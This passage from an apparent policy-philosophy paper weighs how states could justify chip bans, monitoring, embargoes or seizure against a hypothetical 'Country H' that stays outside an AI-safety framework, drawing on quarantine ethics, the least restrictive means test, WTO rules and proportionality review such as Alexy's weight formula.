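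If the burden is large, the duty disappears. Whether a burden is reasonably bearable does not depend on how much good bearing it would do, so no one has a duty to accept an unbearable burden, even to prevent a worldwide catastrophe. The state could still use a weaker justification, which the paper calls constrained consequentialism. It allows quarantine when the expected benefits outweigh the expected burdens, the disease is severe, and the measure is proportionate and no more restrictive than necessary. But the people in quarantine may then have no duty to submit. Members might therefore be right to restrict Country H even if Country H did nothing wrong by resisting.

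Permanent restrictions are harder still to defend as easy rescues. A passer-by who had to pull a child out of the same pond every morning for forty years would give up much more than someone who did it once and ruined their clothes. Limits that a country could easily bear for three weeks might eventually destroy one of its industries if they were permanent. Since Country H's chips have no incubation period, nothing about the danger sets an end date for the restrictions, and members can't judge the harm to the country from the first year alone.

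The paper also considers the burden on each individual, not the total or the average. Suppose a chip ban costs Country H $100 million a year, or an average of $20 per person. If much of the harm falls on 500 patients whose hospital can no longer run a diagnostic system, each of them may lose far more than anyone has a duty to give up, even though the average is small. Members would have to protect those patients before they could call the ban an easy rescue. Nozick used a different argument to reach the related conclusion that people who prohibit a risky activity must compensate those whom the prohibition disadvantages.

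### Dangerous offenders

The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso apply the reasoning behind quarantine to crime. In *Hard-Incompatibilist Existentialism*, they argue that what people do ultimately results from factors beyond their control, so nobody deserves punishment simply for having done wrong. Caruso (2018), in *The Public Health-Quarantine Model*, argues that the state may still detain dangerous criminals to protect others, just as it may sometimes quarantine carriers of dangerous diseases, many of whom are not responsible for being infected. The state must use the least restrictive measure that protects the public, try to rehabilitate the people it detains, and make their lives no worse than safety requires.

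This model could apply to a holdout because it doesn't depend on anyone having done wrong. Its premise about free will is controversial, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on that premise. Shaw (2024), in *Expanding The Scope of The Epistemic Argument to Cover Nonpunitive Incapacitation*, assumes that the model's defenders need not prove that free will is an illusion, since they say that protecting the public can justify detention either way.

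The premise about disease is a bigger problem. Someone known to carry an infection belongs in medical isolation, not quarantine, and self-defence justifies restricting them because the threat is real. A convicted murderer may resemble that patient, but a person who merely seems likely to commit a crime is more like someone exposed to a disease. The analogy works best for medical isolation, even though the model is named after quarantine.

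Michael Corrado, another philosopher who denies that criminals deserve punishment, objects that the state could detain people who have committed no crime. Lemos, in *Free Will Skepticism, Quarantine, and Corrections*, gives this as one of Corrado's two main reasons for rejecting the model. *The Quarantine Model and its Limits* (Lavazza, Levin and Farina, 2023) reports that Pereboom and Caruso, who defend the model, urge great caution about such cases, because the state might abuse the power and because tests of dangerousness are invasive and often unreliable. For some lasting threats, they would monitor people instead of detaining them. But they don't rule out detention before a crime. They think everyone would agree to arrest a person who was going to commit a serious crime within days, if nothing else would stop it.

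McCormick (2023), in *Comments on Gregg Caruso's Rejecting Retributivism*, asks what would stop the state from going much further. If nobody deserves blame, everyone is innocent, including people who have already been violent. Caruso answers that self-defence permits the state to restrict only people who seriously threaten others, and that innocent people pose no such threat. Here "innocent" means harmless rather than blameless, as it does in Wilkinson's account of bystanders. Caruso's answer is consistent, but it protects harmless people only if the authorities can identify them.

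Lavazza and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably tell which offenders are still dangerous. Doctors can release someone from quarantine after a negative test or at the end of the incubation period, but no comparable test shows that an offender has become safe. In one study, widely used commercial software predicted reoffending no better than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. Even with good predictions, the state would detain many harmless people. In an example from the legal scholar Denise Meyerson, 400 violent offenders are due for release and three in four would offend again. If the state keeps all of them in prison, it detains 100 people who would have harmed nobody.

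This slightly overstates the contrast with medicine. *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?* (2019) points out that some quarantines cover people who live in an affected area but have had no close contact with anyone infected. Of every 100 people confined, 95 are harmless in the invented quarantine above, and only 25 in Meyerson's detention. The medical error is easier to accept because it ends after two weeks. Detention takes away a harmless detainee's chance to show that they would have stayed harmless. Country H would have the same difficulty if members removed its chips.

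Caruso would require the state to prove, at regular intervals, that a person is still dangerous enough to detain. Lavazza and colleagues object that parole boards, which would have to judge this, are poor at predicting crime. Regular reviews would not improve the predictions. But if the state bears the burden of proof, poor evidence should lead to release, so the rule protects the detainee even when nobody can predict well.

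Their other main objection concerns people who are dangerous only once. In their example, a woman called Lora kills her mother out of hatred and is no threat to anyone else. Because the model gives the state no reason to detain her afterwards, it might encourage such murders. Pereboom would add fines and short prison terms to deter them, but Caruso refuses because that would reintroduce punishment. Members face a similar choice if they want to restrict Country H to warn other states that are thinking of refusing. Quarantine does not justify a restriction for that purpose, even if the warning has merit.

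Shaw adds that a restriction that isn't meant as punishment needs just as much justification as one that is. Its severity matters most, and years of detention are severe whatever the state calls them. She doesn't require proof that the harm would have happened. If pressing a button carried a 10% risk of destroying the world, she thinks forcing people not to press it would be justified beyond reasonable doubt. By this standard, members would need strong grounds for thinking that the risk from Country H was high enough to warrant the restrictions they imposed, but they wouldn't have to prove that it was going to cause a catastrophe.

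### From persons to states

Country H's government and a few engineers decide what its data centre does. Most of the country's 5 million people, including all of its children, have no say. Suppose 20 countries of this size had similar data centres and one of them was going to build a dangerous system. If members restricted all 20, they would burden 95 million people in the 19 harmless countries, as well as 5 million in the dangerous one, nearly all of whom would have no part in building the system.

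One advantage of self-defence between states is that a defender needs no authority over the attacker. Members could protect their citizens from Country H without being its government, but they would still need evidence that it was a threat.

With that evidence, self-defence might justify limits on the data centre even if they also harmed hospital patients. The doctrine of double effect fits this case better than it fits quarantine. Shaw endorses the view that the doctrine applies only to harms that result from an action, not to harms that are part of it. Confining a healthy person in quarantine is itself the harm, whereas a patient in Country H would suffer as a result of limits on the data centre. This doesn't settle the matter, since philosophers dispute the doctrine and many people think it wrong to harm a bystander even as a side effect.

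A general embargo is much harder to defend. Shaw distinguishes between harming someone to stop a threat they pose and harming someone to use them for a further purpose, as when an attacker's target grabs a bystander as a shield. An embargo meant to impoverish farmers and shopkeepers until they press their government to join uses them in the second way, because they are not the threat and the embargo is supposed to work through their hardship.

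The principle of easy rescue can apply to a population of bystanders, because it does not require anyone to be a threat or to have chosen anything. If each citizen of Country H could help to prevent a catastrophe by giving up $20 a year, they would arguably have a duty to do so whatever their government had decided. But the principle allows a state to enforce such duties on its own people, and members do not govern Country H. Their lack of authority matters little if they only decline to sell it chips, but it matters a great deal if they block sales by other countries or remove chips that Country H already has.

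The public health-quarantine model adds little as a separate justification, because it also rests on self-defence. Predicting a state's behaviour is also harder than predicting an offender's. Parole boards can compare an offender with thousands of others, but members have no such record of countries with unused AI capacity, and one election could change Country H's plans. Pereboom and Caruso's conditions for detention are more useful. Members could restrict Country H only as much as the danger requires, help it use its chips safely, and accept the burden of showing that the danger continues.

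Easy rescue is the best justification for a narrow limit that burdens each person in Country H very little, if the risk is more than negligible. This justification holds even if the country later turns out to have been harmless. Heavier limits on the data centre would have to be justified as self-defence, which requires evidence about Country H that members do not yet have. Neither argument supports a general embargo. Defenders of an embargo would have to show that the catastrophe they feared was bad and likely enough to override the rights of millions of people who threaten nobody.

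## The least restrictive means test

Self-defence and the public health-quarantine model both rule out a restriction if a milder one would stop the threat. The least restrictive means test is a procedure for applying that limit. Members first set their aim and their level of protection, which is the amount of remaining risk they will accept. They then list the available measures, drop any that would leave more risk than they accept, and choose the least restrictive of the rest.

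The test's result depends on the aim. Here the aim is to prevent a dangerous training run, since refusing to join isn't a danger. If members instead aimed to make Country H join, a mild restriction would fail because Country H could tolerate it, and the test would lead them towards an embargo.

### Five measures for Country H

Suppose members have five options, with the invented figures below. Each option's burden is measured in points that combine everything it takes from Country H and its people. The "monitored ban" combines a ban on selling chips to Country H, remote monitoring of its data centre, and an offer of hosted computing, in which members would run Country H's hospital and translation software in their own data centres.

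| Measure | Yearly risk of a dangerous training run | Cost to Country H |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1% | 0 |
| Chip-sale ban | 0.3% | 10 |
| Monitored ban | 0.1% | 15 |
| Full embargo | 0.1% | 200 |
| Seizure of the chips | 0.02% | 500 |

If members accept a yearly risk of up to 0.1%, they must rule out the chip-sale ban and doing nothing. The monitored ban is the least restrictive of the remaining three options, so it is the only one that passes the test. Seizure would leave a fifth as much risk, but this doesn't count in its favour because the monitored ban already meets the limit members chose.

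If members accept a risk of only 0.05%, seizure is the only measure left, so the test selects it instead. Country H's cost rises from 15 to 500, and the yearly risk falls by 0.08 percentage points. By comparison, moving from the chip-sale ban to the monitored ban lowers the risk by 0.2 points at an extra cost of 5. The test does not weigh the extra safety against the extra cost. That is left to balancing, the last stage of proportionality review.

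The test never selects the embargo, because the monitored ban meets any level of protection the embargo could meet, at less than a tenth of the cost. Members who accept these figures could therefore agree to rule out the embargo even if they disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

That result holds only if the monitored ban is available. If monitoring requires devices inside the data centre, Country H can refuse them. Members would then have to drop the monitored ban, and at a 0.1% level the embargo would become the mildest measure left. This gives Country H a strong reason to accept monitoring, but it also gives members who want an embargo a reason to offer monitoring on terms they know Country H will reject. Members should have to look for versions that need less cooperation, such as measuring the data centre's power consumption from outside, before they drop the monitored ban.

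### How the wordings differ

In human rights law, the test protects individuals against governments. The UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation of Provisions* (1984) set out when a state may limit rights under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The state must use "no more restrictive means than are required" for its purpose, and it has the burden of justifying the limit. Friedman and Gostin (2023), in *Human Rights Principles in Public Health Emergencies*, call the principles the chief international instrument in this area; Gostin helped draft them.

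The principles are stricter about emergencies in which a state suspends rights. The state may not do so if ordinary limits would be adequate, and it must direct each measure at an actual or imminent danger. A mere "apprehension of potential danger" is not enough, and Judge Gray held something similar about exposure to smallpox in 1895. The government's own judgement that a measure is strictly necessary is not conclusive. Country H, as a state, could not invoke these principles for itself, but the rule against governments having the last word on necessity is relevant to it because members would otherwise be judging their own case.

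Small changes in wording can change the test substantially. *Emergency Measures and COVID-19* (2020), guidance from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), calls for the least intrusive option among those that "might achieve the desired result". Read literally, this would stop members from going beyond the chip-sale ban, since that ban might be enough. A test based on how much risk each measure leaves avoids this problem.

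*Public Health Ethics* (Childress, Faden and colleagues, 2002) presents an influential version of the test, with five conditions for overriding values such as liberty or privacy: effectiveness, proportionality, necessity, least infringement and public justification. To illustrate necessity, the paper argues that, all else being equal, officials should offer tuberculosis patients incentives to finish their treatment before detaining them. The conditions likewise favour voluntary screening over mandatory screening, and screening selected groups over screening everyone, whenever the milder programme would achieve the goal.

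Upshur sets four conditions for quarantine. Officials must be preventing harm to others, use the least restrictive means, help the people they restrict, and explain their decisions openly. The harm condition rules out quarantine for anthrax, because people don't pass it to one another. The original 2002 version of the conditions, quoted in NCCHPP's *Principles for the Justification of Public Health Intervention* (2016), allows more coercive methods "only when less coercive methods have failed". Childress and colleagues disagree. In many cases, they would let officials use coercion without waiting for milder methods to fail, as long as the officials believe in good faith that coercion is necessary and can give reasons.

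The 2002 wording works badly if a single failure could be catastrophic. Members could not wait for a dangerous model to show that the chip-sale ban was inadequate. They could still try milder measures first, watch for earlier signs of failure, such as smuggled chips, and adopt stricter measures when those signs appeared. Upshur is more cautious about waiting in his article on quarantine, published a year later. He asks officials to try voluntary quarantine before mandatory orders, but also to err on the side of public safety when they don't know whether quarantine will work.

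### Necessity and least infringement

Childress and colleagues list necessity and least infringement as separate conditions. Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, argue that they are the same. In their view, "necessary" must mean that no equally effective measure is less morally objectionable, which is also what least infringement requires. It can't mean that a measure is the only possible way to reach the goal, since there is nearly always another way. In the tuberculosis example, both incentives and detention would work.

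Allen and Selgelid argue that necessity and least infringement can't be separated by using necessity to select the mildest kind of measure and least infringement to select the mildest degree of it. Childress and colleagues hint at this distinction when they write that coercion must be necessary "in degree as well as in kind". Allen and Selgelid's first objection is that there is no sharp line between kinds of measure, since a tax of 1,000,000% on sugary drinks is effectively a ban. Their second is that a milder kind of measure can be worse in a particular case. Taxes usually infringe less than bans, but a tax that applied only in the poorest areas might be so unfair that a nationwide ban would be preferable. Officials should therefore compare particular measures.

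Courts don't always require the least restrictive place of confinement. Rothstein, in *From SARS to Ebola* (2015), describes a homeless woman in Wisconsin who violated a court order requiring her to attend tuberculosis treatment. The authorities held her in a correctional facility, and she asked to go to a hospital instead. The state's supreme court ruled that the law required the least restrictive method of separating her from others, but not the least restrictive building. In California, by contrast, a tuberculosis patient could not be jailed because the statute expressly prohibited it.

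If members compared measures as loosely as the Wisconsin court did, they could choose a "chip-sale ban" without considering its scope. That description would fit both a ban on the most advanced AI chips and a ban on every processor, including those in hospital scanners. Members should list these two bans as separate measures.

Allen and Selgelid also point out that the condition, as Childress and colleagues state it, ranks only equally effective measures. Suppose an education campaign produces 10 units of benefit at a cost of 1, and quarantine produces 20 units at a cost of 10. Education gives far more benefit per unit of cost, but quarantine does twice as much good. Because the two differ in effectiveness, the condition can't be used to choose between them.

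On this strict reading, the test would be of little use to members in deciding about Country H. Only the monitored ban and the embargo carry the same risk, so members could use the test to choose the monitored ban over the embargo, but not to choose between any other pair. Fixing a level of protection makes the test more useful, because every measure that reaches that level then counts as effective enough. But the result then depends on the level chosen, which the test doesn't determine.

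### Liberty and other costs

Upshur's principle is about restrictions on liberty. Childress and colleagues want officials to minimise every kind of moral infringement, including losses of privacy and unfair burdens. Allen and Selgelid call the narrower requirement least restriction and the broader one least infringement. The two requirements can lead to different choices only if the measures differ in more than how much liberty they take away.

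Suppose Country H offers to divide its 2,000 chips among four poorly connected sites instead of accepting remote monitoring. This would make a large training run impractical and would also bring the yearly risk down to 0.1%. The ban and the hosted computing would stay as they are. Monitoring adds 1 point in lost liberty and 4 in lost privacy, because its logs could reveal what hospitals do with patients' records. Dividing the chips adds 3 points in lost liberty and none in lost privacy. Monitoring is therefore preferable under least restriction, which counts only the lost liberty (1 point against 3), while dividing the chips is preferable under least infringement, which counts both losses (3 points against 5).

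Least infringement is a better guide for holdouts than least restriction of liberty. An embargo could leave everyone in Country H free to travel, speak and vote while depriving patients of medicines, and a test that counted only liberty would miss most of the harm. The table includes harms of every kind, so it measures infringement.

Adding up such different harms is difficult, however. Country H might think that monitoring its hospitals does 40 points of harm rather than 4, and members have an interest in the lower figure. They should at least ask Country H which of two equally protective measures it would prefer. If it chose the four sites, they would have good evidence about which measure harmed it less, without having to agree on a scale.

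### Trans fats and the burden of proof

The dispute over trans fat bans shows what happens when nobody knows whether a milder measure would work. Many American cities and states had banned restaurants from using artificial trans fats, which researchers had linked to heart disease. In *Trans Fat Bans and Human Freedom* (2010), Resnik objected that such bans could open the way to excessive government control over food, and that they might be unnecessary because education and mandatory labelling together might work just as well. He accepted that this was an open question, but thought governments should hold off on bans until they had better evidence about the alternatives.

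Wilson and Dawson replied that Resnik had counted only the loss of liberty. They argued that waiting to see whether labels worked would very probably lead to many deaths, and that he had given no reason to think those deaths mattered less than diners' freedom to eat trans fats. They also accused him of counting liberty twice, first when he asked whether a ban was proportionate and necessary, and again under least infringement.

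Allen and Selgelid agree that Resnik should have considered costs other than liberty. But they think Wilson and Dawson misread necessity as a search for the best balance of benefits and costs, when it only ranks equally effective measures. In their view, necessity counts only the costs that a measure itself imposes, so it excludes deaths during a delay, which are "foregone benefits" of acting. They also reject the charge of double counting, because each condition is a requirement that a measure passes or fails, not a factor to be added up. Similarly, a plant needs enough water but not too much, and listing both requirements does not count water twice.

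This is a fair reading of the 2002 text, but Wilson and Dawson's point about delay matters more in practice. Suppose nobody knows whether the chip-sale ban alone would keep Country H's yearly risk at 0.1%, and members could find out by leaving only that ban in place for two years. If the true figure is 0.3%, waiting adds about 0.4 percentage points of risk compared with starting the monitored ban immediately. Members who consider only the burden on Country H would overlook this added risk.

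Childress and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use force, and the Siracusa Principles put it on the state. Allen and Selgelid doubt this for two reasons. First, if officials must justify the harms of acting, people who want to delay should have to justify the harms of not acting. Second, anyone who claims that a milder measure would work equally well should have evidence, since otherwise people could hold up an important measure by naming an alternative. Allen and Selgelid conclude that the framework should stay neutral on who bears the burden.

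Members have to do something about Country H even when the evidence is inconclusive, and neutrality doesn't settle what. It would make more sense to divide the burden of proof according to who has the information. Members know what their own measures can achieve, so they should have to show that the measure they chose reaches their level of protection and explain why the milder ones they considered do not. Country H knows what its data centre does, so if it proposes to divide its chips among four sites, it should supply the facts that make the proposal credible.

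Rothstein points out that even well-informed officials can rarely calculate in advance how necessary or effective a quarantine will be. During the 2003 SARS epidemic, Taiwan quarantined 131,132 people at home, among whom officials found 12 potential cases and confirmed 2. Officials later concluded that the aggressive quarantine had added to public panic and so worked against public health. A harsher measure can therefore be less effective than a mild one once side effects are counted. The table lists the embargo's risk as 0.1%, but the true figure would be higher if the embargo convinced Country H that it needed powerful AI to protect itself.

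Parmet, in *Epidemics & Human Rights*, criticises a narrow, individualistic use of the test and recommends considering effects on the whole population. Considering these effects could count against a harsh measure, as in Taiwan, or in favour of one if several mild measures failed together.

Uncertainty also makes the test unstable when a measure's estimated risk is near the level of protection. Suppose experts see a 60% chance that the monitored ban leaves a yearly risk of 0.1% and a 40% chance that it leaves 0.2%. The average is 0.14%, so the monitored ban fails if the level of protection is 0.1%. If members are sure of the embargo's figure, this small change in the estimate moves the test from the monitored ban, which costs 15, to the embargo, which costs 200.

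Allen and Selgelid suggest replacing pass-or-fail conditions with degrees. Members would judge how effective, proportionate and mild each measure is, and how confident they are in each judgement. The monitored ban would then score slightly lower for leaving slightly too much risk, but it would still score far better than the embargo on burden. The drawback is that strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another. Members who were frightened enough could let seizure's effectiveness outweigh almost any harm to Country H. Under the pass-or-fail test, they couldn't choose seizure if a milder measure reduced the risk enough.

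### One sub-goal at a time

Officials should apply the least restrictive means test separately to each sub-goal of protecting public health. Quarantine, for example, slows the spread of a disease, while medicines help people who already have it. A careless reading of the test might forbid combining measures, as the monitored ban does. If officials could use only the least infringing way to protect the public from a disease, they could not both quarantine people and supply medicines, which Allen and Selgelid think would be absurd.

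A sales ban serves the sub-goal of keeping Country H from acquiring more chips, and monitoring serves the sub-goal of noticing if it starts misusing the ones it has. Members should look for the mildest way to achieve each sub-goal, then check that the combination does enough good to justify its total burden.

Members can also cheat through their choice of sub-goals. If they define a sub-goal as Country H having no chips, only seizure can achieve it, and there are no alternatives to compare. They should define each sub-goal by the danger it removes. "Country H cannot complete a dangerous training run unnoticed" lets members consider monitoring, four separate sites, and technical limits on the chips.

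### Choosing the level of protection

In an epidemic, officials have some guidance on how much risk they can tolerate. A "leaky" quarantine, which doesn't stop every infection, is still useful. Rothstein explains that a quarantine can succeed by bringing new infections below the number of patients who recover or die over the same period, so that the outbreak shrinks. No comparable threshold exists for a technology that could do irreversible harm the first time someone misuses it, so members have no natural stopping point between 0.1% and zero.

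Officials often ignore this guidance even when they have it. In 2014, after Ebola cases reached Dallas and New York, 21 US states ordered 21-day quarantines for health workers returning from treating patients in West Africa. The mean incubation period is 8 to 10 days, and very few people develop symptoms after 14 days. Rothstein thinks workers who had used protective equipment and strict infection control very probably needed only to monitor themselves. The 21-day quarantines also discouraged others from volunteering in West Africa, where they could have helped end the epidemic. Parmet says one problem with the Siracusa Principles is that people find it difficult to accept any risk during an emergency.

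For Country H, a level of zero would rule out every measure in the table, including seizure. The same can happen if members set a low total for all holdouts. Twenty countries at 0.1% each would produce a combined risk of about 2% a year. To bring the total down to 0.1%, members would have to hold each country to roughly 0.005%, and even seizure leaves a risk four times as high. The test doesn't determine how to divide the total risk among the holdouts, so members would have to decide that themselves.

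The same problem arises in trade law, in a more developed form. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* governs import rules that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and unsafe food. It doesn't cover AI chips, but it separates the choice of a level of protection from the choice of means to achieve it. According to the Centre for International Law (2017), its basic aim is to preserve each government's right to choose its level of health protection while preventing misuse of that right to shield domestic producers. *Quarantine and Market Access* (2000) adds that the level doesn't need a scientific basis and doesn't have to be expressed as a number. Australia, for example, describes its own level as "very conservative".

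Article 5.6 limits the measures a government can use to achieve its chosen level of protection. A measure is too restrictive if another one is reasonably available, achieves that level, and is significantly less restrictive to trade. If similar rules applied to AI, Country H could challenge an embargo at the 0.1% level by citing the monitored ban as an alternative. The word "significantly" would give members some leeway, so they might not have to replace a monitored ban that costs 15 with the four-site arrangement that costs 13. At a 0.05% level, Country H would have no alternative to cite, and its challenge to seizure would fail.

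Under the wording of Article 5.6, a complaining state has to identify a better alternative, but who must prove what can depend on the treaty. *United States*, an article about a ban on Chinese poultry, notes that for this reason a complainant might prefer to sue under the WTO's general trade agreement. An import ban easily violates that agreement's rules, and the scientific case for the ban then serves as a justification.

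The sanitary agreement does limit the level itself somewhat. Under Article 5.4, governments should consider how to minimise harm to trade when they set the level. Under Article 5.5, they must avoid arbitrary differences between the levels they apply in different situations, if those differences lead to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. This second rule would help Country H, because members that let their own companies run projects with a 0.3% yearly risk of the same harm would need a good reason to hold Country H to 0.05%.

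Members should also state their level as a number before they look at the list of measures. A vague level such as "very conservative" would let them defend either the monitored ban or seizure, whichever they already wanted. If they had already seen the table, choosing 0.05% would be almost the same as choosing seizure.

Two other rules in the sanitary agreement address gaps that Allen and Selgelid found in the ethical version of the test. When scientific evidence is insufficient, a government may act provisionally on what it knows, but it must look for better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. An importing government must also accept an exporter's different safety measures if the exporter objectively demonstrates that they achieve the importer's level of protection. The exporter must allow reasonable access for inspection and testing, which Country H has so far refused.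 Country H might accept inspectors from a neutral country more readily than the framework's own.

The International Health Regulations apply a similar test to travel. *Revisiting the legality of travel restrictions under international law during COVID-19* quotes Article 43, under which a state's health measures may not restrict traffic or intrude on people more than reasonably available alternatives that would achieve the appropriate level of protection. A state whose additional measures significantly interfere with international traffic must inform WHO within 48 hours and give its public health reasons, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* (2026).

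Needless restrictions can also make the danger harder to detect. When South Africa reported the Omicron coronavirus variant, other countries imposed travel restrictions, and such responses discourage governments from reporting new risks. If Country H handed over its power records and members responded with an embargo, the next holdout would have good reason to withhold its own.

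## Proportionality review when the feared harm is catastrophic

If members accept very little risk, seizing Country H's chips counts as the least restrictive means, however much it harms the country. The seizure can still fail at balancing, the last stage of proportionality review. But if members fear the death of everyone on Earth, almost any restriction may seem worth it.

### The four stages

A well-known version of the review comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Oakes* (1986). Prosecutors had charged Oakes with possessing a narcotic for the purpose of trafficking, and the statute required courts to presume that purpose in anyone who possessed drugs. The Court struck down the presumption because having a small amount of a drug doesn't rationally suggest a plan to sell it. It also set out a test for judging later limits on constitutional rights.

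According to the Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a government that limits a right must justify the limit on the balance of probabilities. The test has four stages. The government's aim must be pressing and substantial (legitimate aim), the limit must be rationally connected to that aim (suitability), it must impair the right no more than is reasonably necessary (necessity), and its benefits must outweigh its harms (balancing). *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* explains that lawyers who treat legitimate aim as part of suitability count only three stages.

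A Canadian government has to define its aim precisely and can't change it later. If members restricted Country H to prevent a dangerous training run, under this rule they couldn't later defend the restriction as a way to make the country join.

Suitability is easy to satisfy, since the government only has to show that the limit may further its aim. *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* (Alexy, 2014) describes a rare failure, a German law that required falconers to pass a shooting exam. The Federal Constitutional Court found that the exam did nothing to promote proper falconry. The same court used the necessity stage to strike down a ban on Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses made of puffed rice. The ban kept shoppers from mistaking them for chocolate, but a label would have worked equally well. Canadian courts are a little more flexible, in that a milder measure doesn't have to achieve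 the aim to exactly the same degree, as long as it does so "in a real and substantial manner".

Balancing, the last stage of proportionality review, is the only stage that takes full account of how badly a measure affects people. Canada's Supreme Court has seldom relied on it to strike down a law. The Department of Justice Canada cites *R. v. K.R.J.* (2016) as the only case in which a limit passed the first three stages and failed at balancing.

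### Enhorn v. Sweden

The necessity and balancing stages both mattered in *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), a European Court of Human Rights case. Eie Enhorn learned in 1994 that he had HIV and had passed it to a younger man. A county medical officer told him to inform sexual partners of his infection, use condoms, limit his drinking and keep his medical appointments. He missed five appointments that autumn. In February 1995 a Swedish court ordered him into hospital for up to three months.

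Swedish courts kept extending Enhorn's isolation order, which stayed in force for almost seven years. He ran away several times, so he spent only about a year and a half in hospital. Because he was known to be infected, his confinement was medical isolation rather than quarantine and should have been easier to justify.

The European Court of Human Rights accepted that HIV was dangerous to public health. It then asked whether confinement was a last resort, meaning that the authorities had considered less severe measures and found them insufficient. Sweden said it had tried voluntary measures for about five months before the first confinement order, but it gave no example of a milder measure it had considered after that. The medical officer had told the Swedish court that Enhorn needed to see a psychiatrist, but had never instructed him to. There was also no evidence that he had infected anyone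 while at large.

The Court found a violation of Enhorn's right to liberty and awarded him €12,000. It added that orders spanning almost seven years had failed to strike a fair balance between his liberty and the need to stop the virus. Sweden lost on necessity because it couldn't show that it had looked for a milder measure, though the judges didn't identify one that would have worked. Members who seized Country H's chips would need a record of the alternatives they had considered and would have to update it each time they renewed the seizure.

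### Strict scrutiny and American quarantine law

American courts instead apply strict scrutiny when a law burdens a fundamental right or classifies people by race. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored to serve it. A law usually fails this test if it is badly over-inclusive or if a less restrictive law would serve the interest as well. Most other laws need only a rational link to a legitimate interest, so the outcome depends heavily on which test a court chooses.

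Strict scrutiny also has no separate balancing stage. Once a court accepts that an interest is compelling and that no narrower law would protect it, the law stands, however heavy the burden it imposes. Preventing billions of deaths is clearly a compelling interest, so a case like Country H's would depend almost entirely on whether the law is narrowly tailored.

Courts have not settled which standard applies to quarantine. In *Jew Ho v. Williamson* (1900), a federal court struck down a quarantine that San Francisco imposed during a plague outbreak, because it was racially motivated and poorly suited to stopping the disease. Many scholars and some lower courts now borrow from the law on psychiatric commitment and would require strong evidence that a quarantine is the least restrictive way to protect the public. But after the Ebola quarantines of 2014, at least two federal courts refused to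 let claims proceed because that standard was not well enough established. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued new quarantine rules in 2017, it said it would seek to use the least restrictive means, but the rules don't require it to.

### Alexy's weight formula

In *Oakes*, the Supreme Court of Canada required a more important aim for a more harmful measure. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, turns this idea into a formula. Each side of the dispute gets a score:

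score = intensity × abstract weight × reliability

Intensity measures how badly the restriction interferes with a right and, on the other side, how badly the protected interest would suffer without the restriction. A light effect scores 1, a moderate one 2 and a serious one 4. Abstract weight is the importance of a right or interest apart from the particular case, and it can take the same three values. Reliability measures how well the evidence supports each side's factual assumptions. Reliable assumptions score 1, plausible ones 1/2, and those that are "not evidently false" 1/4.

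Suppose members want to impose a moderate restriction on Country H because of a serious but speculative danger. If the abstract weights are equal, they cancel out. The danger scores 4 × 1/4 = 1. The effect of the restriction is certain, so it scores 2 × 1 = 2. Dividing the danger's score by the restriction's gives 1/2, which is less than 1, so the restriction fails. (Alexy divides the other way round and would get 2, with the same verdict.)

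The table gives the results for a serious danger when the abstract weights are equal and the restriction's effects are certain. In a tie, Alexy lets the legislature decide whether to impose the restriction.

| Evidence for the danger | Danger's score | Light restriction (1) | Moderate restriction (2) | Serious restriction (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 4 | Passes | Passes | Tie |
| Plausible | 2 | Passes | Tie | Fails |
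| Not evidently false | 1 | Tie | Fails | Fails |

The formula can also be used to reveal judgements a court left unstated. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the criminal ban on cannabis although it found only plausible support for the claim that the ban was necessary. Even a danger with the highest rating of 4 would therefore score only 4 × 1/2 = 2. Alexy infers that the court must have considered the ban at most a moderate interference with liberty, a surprisingly low rating for a criminal prohibition.

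The verdict on Country H is insecure because it assumes equal abstract weights, and Alexy accepts that life has a higher abstract weight than general freedom of action. If life gets 4 and the freedom to buy chips gets 1, the danger's score rises to 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4, and the restriction passes. Country H could answer that its hospitals need the chips, so lives are at stake on both sides and the weights should be equal again. The result then depends on how directly the restriction threatens patients.

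The result also depends on the scale. Alexy offers an alternative with nine grades of intensity, each worth twice the one below, from 1 to 256. He thinks doubling suits rights because their resistance to interference grows faster than the interference itself. On this scale, the gravest danger on the weakest evidence scores 256 × 1/4 = 64. A restriction in the middle of the scale scores 16, so it now passes easily. Alexy says the reliability scale can be refined too. If it had nine grades, each worth half the one above, the weakest evidence would be worth 1/256 and the restriction would fail again. Calling one case "light" and another "serious" ranks them, but doesn't establish that one is exactly twice as bad as the other.

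Alexy acknowledges that the numbers only illustrate the structure of an argument, and that people still have to give reasons for each rating. Used this way, the formula is helpful because members would have to say how serious the danger is and how good their evidence is, and Country H could dispute each rating separately.

### Is there a common scale?

Some critics think such ratings can't be compared at all, because no unit measures both a lost hospital service and a small chance of catastrophe. Alexy quotes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that because there are no rational standards for weighing, judges do it arbitrarily or out of unreflective habit.

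Alexy answers that judges use a rough scale to compare how important each thing is from the point of view of the constitution, rather than comparing the two directly. His example is a case about *Titanic*, a German satirical magazine that called a paraplegic army reservist a "born murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks in damages, which the Federal Constitutional Court considered a serious interference with free expression. It rated the first insult as a moderate harm at most, because the magazine had given other people joke birth names too, so that insult could not justify damages. It rated the second as a serious humiliation, so damages for it could stand. People can disagree with these ratings, but they can examine the court's reasons for them.

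This answer works for judges who share a constitution. Alexy himself says that values become incommensurable once people give up a common point of view. Country H has rejected the framework, so members can't settle the dispute by asking what matters from the framework's point of view. They would need standards that Country H also accepts, such as human rights treaties it has joined. Without such standards, they could still weigh the two sides, but Country H would have little reason to accept the result.

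*How to compare the length of lines to the weight of stones* points out that the critique of balancing matters in practice only if there is a convincing alternative. Members have to restrict Country H or leave it alone, and either choice puts one set of interests ahead of another. Counting expected deaths is one alternative, since it provides a common unit.

### Eight million expected deaths

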